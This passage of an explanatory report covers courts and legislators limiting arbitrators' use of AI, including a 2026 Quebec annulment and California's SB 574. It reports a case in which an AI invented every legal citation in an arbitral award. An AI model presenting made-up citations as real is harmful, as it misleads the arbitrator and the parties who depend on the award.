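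Courts and legislators are also limiting how much an arbitrator can leave to AI. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an award in which AI had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown interprets the ruling as allowing AI to assist an arbitrator but not to drive the decision (*Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, 2026). According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the court asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties chose. That leaves some room to argue that the case is different when parties knowingly choose an AI judge.

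California went further in September 2026. Its new law, SB 574, prohibits arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). The AAA had opposed the bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) notes. It is unclear whether a human who revises an AI's draft award has delegated part of the decision. The law also doesn't mention contracts in which software releases the money as soon as an AI panel reaches a verdict. A court might treat such a panel as an acceptance test written into the contract rather than as an arbitrator. The software may pay the wrong side before a court decides, and the other side would then have to sue to recover the money.
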